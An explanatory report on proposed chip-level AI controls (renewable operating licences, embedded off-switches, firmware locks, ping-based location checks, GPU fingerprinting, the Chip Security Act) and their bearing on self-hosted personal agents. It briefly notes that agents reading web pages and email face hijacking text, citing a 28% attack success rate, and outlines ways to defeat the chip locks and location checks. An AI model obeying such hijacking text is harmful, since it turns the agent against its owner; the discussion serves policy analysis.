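# Chip-level controls and the independence of self-hosted personal AI agents

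## Personal AI agents and the chips they run on

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts over time on behalf of one person. It might sort that person's mail, watch for a cheaper train ticket, and write a small program when no existing one will do, and it keeps working while the user sleeps. Usually a company runs the agent on its own servers and the user pays for access, but some people run theirs at home on a machine they own.

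Over the last few years, researchers and policymakers have looked at building controls into AI chips. A chip might need a new licence periodically to keep running, or it might report its location or limit what it will compute. These proposals mostly concern data centres and export rules. But home machines depend on chips from the same small group of companies, and a control inside the chip operates below any software the owner can install. Whoever held that control would have some power over a personal agent, which its owner may have moved home to keep out of anyone else's control.

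### Renting an agent and hosting one

An agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights (or parameters). Training is the long computation that finds good values for the weights, and for the biggest models it takes a data centre full of chips. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, which takes much less computation. Both are mostly multiplication and addition, so people run them on AI accelerators, chips designed for this arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights for anyone to download and run. The rest of the agent is an ordinary program, such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, that passes the user's requests to the model and carries out the actions the model's output calls for.

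If a supplier runs the agent, the model stays on the supplier's servers. As Oberoi explains in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (2026), the prompt and its accompanying data leave the device, and a server processes them and sends back a response. The user has to trust the supplier with every request. The supplier can also swap the model overnight, add rules about what it will help with, or close the account.

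A self-hosted agent runs on hardware the user owns and holds. The weights are on the user's disk, and inference happens on the user's accelerator. A developer that later regrets publishing the model can take down the download page but can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

The two arrangements can differ by as little as one line in a settings file. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for an open-weight model from August 2026, includes OpenClaw instructions that point the agent to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), an announcement from Hugging Face, which hosts the download, includes OpenClaw settings for the same model with the address of a rented Hugging Face server and an access token. Both setups use the same weights and agent program, but the Hugging Face one depends on an account that someone else can close.

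### A home agent in late 2026

Muse Glimmer is a fair example of what people can run at home now. It has about 30 billion parameters, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it. Meta compressed the weights to roughly four bits each, so the 16.8 GB file fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Meta reports an average performance loss of 1% over 15 benchmarks from that compression. On an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, the model produces about 75 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 233 with a small helper model that drafts text for the main one to check. On a MacBook with an M5 Max chip, it produces 27 tokens a second, or 50 with the helper. Even the MacBook speeds are faster than most people read, and the model needs no cloud service or network connection.

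Meta's own tests put Muse Glimmer 30B mostly ahead of Qwen3.6-27B, a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the independent Artificial Analysis index puts it slightly behind. Either way, models of this size do useful work. Willison (2026) quotes Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, the software many people use to run models at home. Gerganov had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half on two of his own machines. He described the tasks as small and mundane, "nothing really impressive", but found the model a definite help. He is hardly a typical user, and his work was programming rather than errands, so this is evidence about the model more than about home agents in general.

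The hardware is now an ordinary retail product. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced small desktop PCs from ASUS, Dell and MSI that Nvidia markets for running "personal AI agents 24/7". They have up to 128 GB of memory, shared by the processor and graphics chip, and Nvidia says they can run models of 120 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer would take up about an eighth of that 128 GB. For example, one of these PCs could store Muse Glimmer on its disk and run Hermes Agent day and night to do one household's errands.

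Richer owners can run much larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters running on two Apple Mac Studios, each with up to 512 GB of memory. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, describes the same model running on a cluster of eight machines from another Nvidia desktop line, the DGX Spark.

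Most owners currently give up a real amount of capability for independence. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, on data that runs to about May. That figure is for the strongest open models, and most of those are far too big to run on a home computer. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that coming near the frontier at home takes specialised hardware or a lot of very expensive memory.

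### Where an outsider can still reach in

An agent depends on a stack of things, and someone other than its user may control any of them.

| Layer | Agent run by a supplier | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier can replace, retrain or filter it at any time | Nobody else can change the owner's copy |
| Account | The supplier can suspend it, reprice it or read what passes through | There is none |
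| Operating system | The supplier controls the one on its servers | Microsoft, Apple or a Linux distributor supplies it and its updates |
| Firmware | The supplier and its hardware vendors control it | The PC maker and the chipmaker write it |
| Chip | The chipmaker fixes its design | The chipmaker fixes its design |
| Network | A cut connection puts the agent out of reach | A cut connection strands the agent, but it keeps running |

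Self-hosting removes the supplier's hold on the model and the account. It does nothing about the other four layers, at least not by itself.

Even at the model and account layers, the gain in independence depends on how the owner sets up the agent. Nvidia's Switchyard software, which Walker says is now available in Hermes Agent, sends everyday tasks to the local model and harder ones to models in the cloud. This is a sensible way to get around the weakness of small models, but it makes the owner depend on a supplier again for the tasks they probably care about most.

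Hosting the model at home does not protect a personal agent from being hijacked. An agent that reads web pages and email will encounter text that strangers wrote to hijack it. Meta reports that 28% of such attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer in one test.

An owner who distrusts the supplier of an operating system can switch to another system, but on the new Nvidia machines this is only partly possible so far. Delgado describes the first versions of Linux for RTX Spark laptops as experimental, with compatibility that may vary by device. The installation instructions also require owners to install all available updates through Windows Update first, because the machine gets its new firmware that way. Owners of ASUS laptops have to run a further update in an ASUS app. The firmware installed through Windows stays in the machine after the switch to Linux.

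Firmware is the software inside a hardware component that makes it work. Zhao and Lie argue in *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?* that hardware is no longer as fixed as people tend to think, because firmware now does jobs that fixed circuits used to do, a change they call "firmwarization". Anyone able to supply new firmware for a chip in a home agent can therefore change how the chip behaves after the owner has bought it, for better or worse.

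Cryptography determines who has that power. A public-key signature uses a pair of large numbers called keys. The holder of the private key can sign a file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one, and the check fails if even one character of the file changes. Secure boot uses signatures to control what runs when a device starts. The maker fixes a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in the chip at the factory. When the device powers on, a small program in permanent memory checks the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware can then check the next piece of software in the same way, and so on. In attestation, a device sends someone else a signed report of the hardware and software it is running.

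Secure boot is mostly good for owners, since it stops a thief or a virus from installing fake firmware. On most PCs the owner can also switch off the check on the operating system, which is one reason people can install Linux. The owner usually can't switch off the checks inside the processor and the graphics chip. Whoever holds the private key decides what firmware those chips will run, and the buyer doesn't get that key.

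### Why anyone wanted to govern AI through chips

The idea of using this machinery for public policy grew out of export control. In October 2022, and again a year later, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These rules assume an ability to check who is using a chip, and for what, after the sale, but they provide no means of doing so (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), and smugglers took advantage of this gap.

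Three publications from early 2024 set out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed mechanisms inside the chip as a tool of national security. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from the research organisation RAND, examined whether chips with the right restrictions could be exempt from the export rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, argued more broadly that computing power is a good place to regulate AI.

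Ansari sums up their argument in three properties of computing power. It is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings full of machines and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop someone from buying chips. And it is quantifiable, because one can count arithmetic operations and use the count as a rough measure of what a model can do. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, since anyone can copy them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a handful of companies dominate the supply, with Nvidia designing most of the chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC making them. They use "hardware-enabled mechanism" for any function in a chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts how people use the chip after it is sold.

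These chip-level controls were aimed at large AI developers, not at people running agents on their own computers. O'Gara and colleagues focus on developers that train models on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at a time, and call it "both more feasible and more desirable" to concentrate on those few than on the many smaller users. They report that, as of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for those chips could leave nearly all other users unaffected. The legal thresholds of the time also targeted large developers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and a US executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. At its full advertised speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, an RTX Spark desktop would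 need more than 300 years to reach the lower EU threshold.

That should reassure owners to some extent, but the same literature also gives reasons for concern. O'Gara and colleagues count it as a merit of these mechanisms that governments could later find uses for them that nobody can foresee today. They also suggest that chipmakers might use them to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who link large numbers of gaming GPUs together for AI training. Those customers aren't households, but many home machines use the same kind of chip. Ansari observes that the easiest way to monitor AI computing is through records that cloud companies already keep, which don't cover machines on the user's own premises. A government that one day wanted to see or stop what home agents were doing would have few options, and using the chip would be an obvious one.

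### What would count as an override

Many restrictions on an agent don't reduce its owner's independence. Nvidia's OpenShell software, for instance, confines an agent to a sealed-off part of the machine and enforces rules about what it may touch, but the user writes the rules and can change them. An override, by contrast, lets someone other than the owner stop or alter what a machine runs, even after it has been sold.

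Such a power could involve halting, which is stopping or slowing the computation the agent depends on, or steering, which is changing what the agent does while it keeps running. An owner would have reason to fear steering more, since a stopped agent is easier to notice than a steered one. Where the control depends on signed permissions, the override belongs to the key holder, meaning whoever controls the secret keys used to sign them. The key holder might be a chipmaker, a state, or a chipmaker acting on a state's orders.

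Two questions therefore matter to someone with an agent at home: which of the proposed chip controls would amount to an override, and how long that override would last if the owner tried to remove it.

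## Operating licences that a chip must renew to keep running

The operating licence is the plainest override among the proposed controls. It is a signed permission for a limited amount of computing. Once the chip has used it up, it needs another, which the owner can't create. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into licences, which set how much work the chip may do; meters, which count the work; and throttling actions, which slow or stop the chip when it has no valid licence. Operating licences are separate from the export licences that governments give to chip sellers and from software licences like Muse Glimmer's.

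### The embedded off-switch, step by step

The most detailed hardware design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It scatters thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across an AI accelerator. Each block does some simple job that the rest of the chip depends on. It might add numbers, or it might send data left when an address begins with 0 and right when it begins with 1. The block does this job only while it has some usage allowance left, and it gets the allowance like this:

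1. The chip powers on. Every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can't compute anything useful yet.
2. Each block makes a nonce, which is a random number for a single use. The chip passes the nonces to the key holder, probably through the owner's computer and internet connection.
3. If the key holder approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
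5. Every operation lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations fail.

An owner who gets a new licence before the allowance runs out won't notice any interruption.

The nonce stops people from using a licence twice. A licence works only with its own nonce, so last week's licence is useless today. With nonces of 128 bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new one repeats any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. (A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would get through that many in five years, at two licences per block per day.)

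The public key used to check the signatures is built into the chip's wiring, so an owner can't replace it with their own. Nor can an owner extract the matching private key, because it is never on the chip.

These blocks take up little room. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 billion transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million, about 0.5% of a chip that size. The engineering is harder, because thousands of extra blocks complicate a chip's layout, and Petrie concedes that a faulty block could lock out an owner with a valid licence.

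### Why no "off" signal is needed

This is a dead man's switch, like the pedal on some trains that applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing it. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection.

If the key holder had to send a command to stop the chip, someone with an agent at home could unplug the network cable and carry on. With a dead man's switch, unplugging the cable also cuts off the supply of licences. A self-hosted agent can normally keep running without a connection, but under this design it can do so only until the chip's current allowance runs out.

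Renewable licences also make it very easy to stop a machine. The key holder only has to stop signing renewals, without finding the machine, breaking into it or even knowing who owns it. An agent could stop running because a government wanted it to, or because a licence office closed for the holidays and nobody had automated the renewals.

### A version that needs only new firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), published a year and a half earlier, describes a simpler lock that needs no new silicon. The licence is a small file containing the chip's ID number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The firmware checks that the ID belongs to this chip, that the licence number is higher than any already used, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records the licence number and lets the chip run,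 counting down the allowed cycles. When none are left, it looks for another licence, and if there isn't one, the chip stops running.

The paper's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that would last just under six days.

The chip needs three security features for this to work. Secure boot blocks firmware that the chipmaker hasn't signed. Rollback protection blocks firmware from before the lock existed. Memory that the owner can't rewrite stores the record of used licences. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 seems to have all three, although it may have little protected memory to spare. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

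This version could reach chips people have already bought, which should worry owners more than anything else about it. A card could be sold with no licence requirement and gain one in an update, which rollback protection would then prevent the owner from undoing. Owners could decline the update, but Petrie suggests that governments might compel it, or that it could become a condition of keeping the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. Easy approval would matter little to a household buying one graphics card, but government compulsion or the threat of losing a warranty could get anyone to install the update.

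In some ways the firmware version is more convenient. An owner can store several licence files in advance, and can get licences for chips with no network connection by sending in their ID numbers by email or through a website. The regulator's public key is in the firmware, so the chipmaker could replace the key with an update.

A single failure can undo the whole lock. If a signed firmware release has a serious bug, any chip that stays on that release remains vulnerable indefinitely. If the chipmaker's signing key leaks, anyone who has it can make firmware that lacks the lock but that the chip still accepts as genuine.

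### What the designs are supposed to withstand

The table sets out the main kinds of attack in the two papers and the defence that each version offers.

| Attack | Firmware version | Embedded version |
|---|---|---|
| Using a licence again | Protected memory keeps the numbers of used licences | Each licence works with only one nonce |
| Loading firmware without the lock | Secure boot and rollback protection | The lock is in the circuits, so new firmware can't remove it |
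| Computing by a route that avoids the check | The check accompanies operations that the chip performs often | Auditors confirm that every route passes through several blocks |
| Disturbing or editing the circuits | Extra meters, and inspections for tampering | Thousands of separate blocks, each packed in beside the logic it controls |
| Planting a backdoor | Outside review and rewards for reporting bugs | Audits of the design, and imaging of a sample of finished chips |
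| Stealing the licence key | Several regulators sign each licence | Several signers, and different keys for different batches of chips |

Petrie points out that security usually favours the attacker, who has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. Thousands of independent blocks reverse this, because if an attacker defeated one block, most of the others would still stop the chip from computing properly. Some blocks could also use different cryptographic algorithms, in case a quantum computer breaks one of them, and others could use no cryptography and rely on a long secret that the key holder also has.

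In another design, Petrie and several colleagues put the whole lock in a single "guarantee processor", which sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. Ansari finds the single processor easier to protect physically, but it is again a single point of failure. The blocks scattered across the chip provide redundancy but have no enclosure to protect them.

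None of these defences is absolute. The embedded design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a rich organisation outside government, such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. Petrie also sets a more ambitious goal of resisting a state that has physical possession of the chips.

This threat model doesn't consider a person with one graphics card. If a specialist laboratory could unlock a chip for $100,000, the design would still work against the secret project, which would have to spend its entire $1 billion budget to unlock 10,000 chips. The lock would also hold against a household, which wouldn't pay $100,000 to free one graphics card. The owner's best hope would be that someone else discovers a cheap flaw that works on every chip of the same model, which is how many earlier locks have failed. Such a flaw seems more likely in the firmware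 version, where the whole lock depends on one program.

Petrie also wants the blocks to be safe from anyone exploiting them to shut out legitimate users, leak data or tamper with results. That is a good aim, but it protects the owner only from outsiders and not from the key holder, whose approval makes a use legitimate. The paper leaves open how anyone would decide whom to approve, and mentions national regulators or treaty members as possible authorities. The firmware paper says only that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide, because they have their own interests, such as avoiding bad publicity from turning a customer down.

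### A home server on a one-day licence

Suppose Marta keeps a server in a cupboard, with a graphics card, Muse Glimmer on the disk, and an agent that handles her mail and bookings. Suppose also that her graphics card has security blocks, though no card on sale does, and that the server's ordinary processor has none.

Her licences are for one day, but the blocks count operations, not hours, so "one day" has to mean some quantity of work. If it means the work of writing nonstop for 24 hours at 75 tokens a second, each licence covers about 6.5 million tokens. If her agent uses half a million tokens a day, that is about 8% of the allowance, and a one-day licence could last her almost two weeks. To make the licence lapse after a calendar day, the key holder would need a clock in the chip that she couldn't turn back.

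On most days she would not notice the server sending a batch of nonces, about 160 kB for 10,000 blocks, and receiving the licences in return. The key holder would learn that her card was in use and roughly how heavily. The firmware paper suggests that licence applications could also require the owner's details, the chip's location and the purpose of the computing.

If the renewal is refused, the agent keeps answering mail until the allowance reaches zero. Then the card stops, possibly while the model is halfway through a sentence. The server stays on, and the agent program can still start, open the calendar and fetch new mail, but its requests to the model fail. Marta could run the model on the ordinary processor at a small fraction of the speed, or rent one from a supplier, though she bought the server to avoid that dependence. She also couldn't use the card for anything else. In *Hardware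 Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that switching off a whole chip stops harmless work along with whatever caused the alarm.

Some versions would slow Marta's card instead. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. If her agent slowed in proportion, it would write 0.75 tokens a second, and a 400-token email would take about nine minutes.

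**If the connection fails**, the effect on the card is the same as a refusal, because no licence arrives in either case, but Marta can do something about a failed connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. At home, Marta could connect the server through her phone. She might also request several licences in a row while the connection is good. Their allowances would add up if the key holder signed them all, but she would lose them all the next time the power went off.

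**The machine restarts.** This is the case most likely to annoy her, because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. After even a one-minute power cut, the agent can't resume until the card gets new licences, which requires both the internet connection and the key holder's servers to be working. If a storm took out the power and the broadband, she would have no agent until the broadband came back, even if the power returned at once. The firmware version also loses the unused part of the current licence, but it could start again from a spare licence without a connection.

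Frequent restarts might use up the memory in some blocks. Petrie sketches a block that has no random number generator and makes its nonces from a counter, permanently burning one bit of memory for each licence. Two thousand bits would cover daily licences for five years. A machine that restarted several times a day would need extra licences and could run out of bits years sooner, and the block could then make no new nonces.

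**The keys are lost.** If someone destroyed every copy of the private keys, nobody could sign a licence again. Running cards would continue until they used up their allowance or lost power, and would then be "permanently disabled", in Petrie's words. A chipmaker could rescue the firmware version by sending out a new public key, but it couldn't change the wiring of a chip in Marta's cupboard. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several distant places. This should protect against fires and hackers, but an owner who expects to keep a card for ten years also needs the organisation holding the keys to still exist and still support old cards.

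In all these cases, Marta's files survive. The embedded design stops the chip's logic and has no function for erasing anything. The model's weights are still on the disk, along with the agent program, its notes about her and all her mail. She would lose only what was in the card's memory, such as a half-written reply. If she could still buy or borrow another computer with an unlocked chip, she could copy everything to it and have the agent running again the same evening.

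### How much of this exists

According to Ansari, nobody had a working prototype of an embedded off-switch as of April 2026. Ansari rates the idea as technically plausible but still in need of research. Licensing that builds on security features already in commercial chips rates higher, because it would take engineering work but no fundamental research. In July, Ma and Forzani still described chip-level enforcement as mostly policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build from. Their own circuits slow a chip by restricting its memory system. These cut performance by up to 80%, but only in a simulation of an older Nvidia GPU.

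Treaty planners have nonetheless started to count on the technology. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found firmware-based licensing in three and kill switches in four. *Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer to personal agents by proposing signed licences for deployed AI agents whose deployers opt in. Each licence would have a computing budget and an expiry date. A chip could check the licence without a network connection, and the device would halt when the budget or the time ran out.

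Funding for prototypes has been modest by the standards of chip design. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that versions of licensing technology already exist, but that the Center for a New American Security thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Nvidia sells similar technology to businesses that divide a GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one physical computer. Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* says that each virtual machine fetches a licence over the network, normally when it starts, and gradually loses performance if it can't get one. In an older version of the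 software, Nvidia slowed AI programs on an unlicensed machine after 20 minutes. After 24 hours it disabled CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* confirms that full performance returns once the machine gets a licence.

A licence that stops AI work after a day without contact is already an ordinary commercial product. It differs from Petrie's designs in two ways. Nvidia enforces it in driver software rather than in the chip's own circuits, and an unlicensed machine starts at full speed and then gets worse, whereas Petrie's blocks start at zero.

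Intel's On Demand programme shipped server processors with some features switched off, and customers could pay once to unlock them or pay according to use. RAND's researchers had pointed to the programme as a sign that such licensing was commercially viable. But customers resented paying again for circuits they had already bought, and in November 2025 Intel archived the supporting software. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* takes this as strong evidence that Intel has abandoned the programme. However, Intel was locking extra features that customers could do without, and a government that required licences for the whole chip wouldn't depend on customers' approval.

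Nvidia has publicly opposed any such requirement. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on the company's blog, Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In September 2026 the company launched Sentry, which the press called a kill switch. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes a security platform that monitors agents from outside and can quarantine one within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) describes Sentry as a mix of hardware and software safeguards. Sentry is aimed at the agent's behaviour, and neither report mentions a licence that the chip has to renew.

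Ansari's figures suggest that if a leading chipmaker started on a full hardware version today, it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the chips would take about four more years to spread widely. That would put widespread use between 2032 and 2034. A firmware version could arrive much sooner, so if a licence requirement ever comes to home machines, it may well arrive first as an update to a card the owner already has.

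## Location checks on AI chips

Location checks are further along than operating licences. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free program that customers can use to prove which of its GPUs they have and where they are. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the program for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs. The program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

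Location checks are meant to catch smugglers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and it can be diverted at each step.

A location check doesn't itself stop a chip from working, but it matters to someone with an agent at home because a key holder could refuse to renew the chip's licence until the chip passed the check.

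### How delay limits distance

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, could locate a chip, but it is easy to fake and works badly inside data centres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200. The paper favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, a method now usually called ping-based location verification.

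The checker sets up servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a nonce, the same kind of single-use random number that Petrie's licences use. This time the chip signs the nonce, using a private key stored inside it. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and records how long the answer took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each landmark therefore gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

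That is often enough to rule out a country. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a chip that answers a Tokyo landmark within 10 milliseconds over fibre can't be there. But radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light through glass, so a smuggler with a radio link could answer in the same time from up to 1,500 km away. To rule out mainland China even then, a checker in Tokyo would want the answer within about 7 milliseconds.

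### Fooling the check

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer would require a signal to travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close by, while a slow one might be due to distance, a busy network or poor Wi-Fi.

This holds only if the checker assumes the fastest possible signal. A checker might instead assume the slower speed of ordinary internet traffic to get a smaller circle. IAPS warns that an adversary could then use dark fibre, a private cable with no congestion and few detours, to answer sooner than expected. If the checker assumed that messages travel at half the speed of light in fibre, it would conclude from a 10-millisecond answer that the chip was within 500 km, when a chip on a direct private cable could be 1,000 km away.

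Copying the key is a more serious attack because it defeats the check without manipulating timing. Someone who extracts the private key from a chip can put it in a decoy near the landmark. The decoy answers promptly with valid signatures, while the real chip can be anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia's chips keep these keys in a security system that the company did not design to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker might be able to extract them with equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip.

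### Identifying a chip without a key

In a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel propose recognising the chip by its physical quirks. No two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel, and the test program makes them race to add 1 to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies between GPUs and serves as the chip's fingerprint.

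A single fixed fingerprint would be no better than a key, since a smuggler could record it and play it back. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that changes which threads take part in the race and how long each one waits. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds that it had not used with that chip before, and check both the fingerprint and the time taken.

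Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs rented from a cloud provider. They used two seeds and ran each ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. Eight of each ten runs served as the stored record, and the other two tested whether the program could identify the right GPU. It did so 98.8% of the time from one test run, and every time when it used the better match from two. In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

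These are promising results from a very small test. Tee and Happel say they still need to find out whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, moves or changes temperature, and whether the method can tell far more GPUs apart. The timing requirement looks harder to meet in practice, since each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If a smuggler made the program 1% faster, for example by running the chip above its rated speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would let the chip sit 2,900 km farther away without its answer arriving late.

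Fingerprints also pose a privacy risk to individual owners. The counter race comes from earlier research on such risks in WebGPU, a system that lets web pages use a visitor's graphics chip. An owner can't change this kind of fingerprint by reinstalling software, and collecting it doesn't require a key from Nvidia.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough study of whether location checks are worth doing is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study evaluates five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

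Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with pings. Inspections didn't find more smuggled chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious ping results, because these are leads that someone has to check in person.

CSET says that a location-check system is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS was more optimistic two years earlier, when it estimated that a software-only system would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

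CSET also says that the weaknesses of location checks have had too little attention. Voltgrid News reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. Pings also don't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet and use it as much as it likes, while the GPU's ping responses correctly place it in Malaysia. A well-funded smuggler might also be able to fake the ping responses.

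For individual owners, the way CSET would organise the system matters more than its accuracy. CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip is meant to be, even after it has had several owners. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This tracking makes sense for smuggling investigations, because a register that lost track of a chip at its first resale would be nearly useless. If anyone extended the register to home machines, it would follow a second-hand graphics card from one owner to the next.

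### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a detailed version to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to tell whether anyone has illegally diverted them. It would apply only to chips for AI data centres, and not to chips inside the United States.

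Regular on-site audits could take the place of a ping, and so could regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Exporters might have to tell the government whenever a check fails to clear a chip or finds signs of tampering. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

One clause addresses the fear of remote control. It says that nothing in the Act should be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches or geofencing (making a device work only inside a permitted area). Another clause says the same about location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

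The wording looks weaker than that, because a law that doesn't direct an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it. A court might well read the clause as a ban, since it would otherwise have little point, but an owner who wanted certainty would prefer the words "the Secretary may not".

The gap matters because the Act would also require studies of stronger mechanisms. Within two years, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary would have to consider what "enhancements" to add. These studies must cover ways to prevent chip tampering, and may cover any other method for the "prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". An operating licence would fit that description. For up to two years after finishing a study, the Secretary could make an enhancement compulsory for exported chips. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the last study would be due at the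 end of 2031, and the power to act on it would last until about 2033. The Secretary would have to give priority to reducing privacy and security risks, which offers some protection.

The main requirement has changed a good deal between versions:

| Version | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|
| July 2025 draft | Audits, company certifications, pings or other mechanisms |
| August 2025 amendment | A mechanism "that permits location verification" |
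| March 2026 committee version | Verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026 amendment | Verification of illegal diversion, as far as the Secretary's own recommendations support it |

The first two texts are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) and a later amendment submitted to the House (2025). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee version and complains that its deadlines are much longer than the original bill's, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure. Rehman also notes that the audits are only "periodic". A smuggler can borrow chips for an inspection if its date is predictable.

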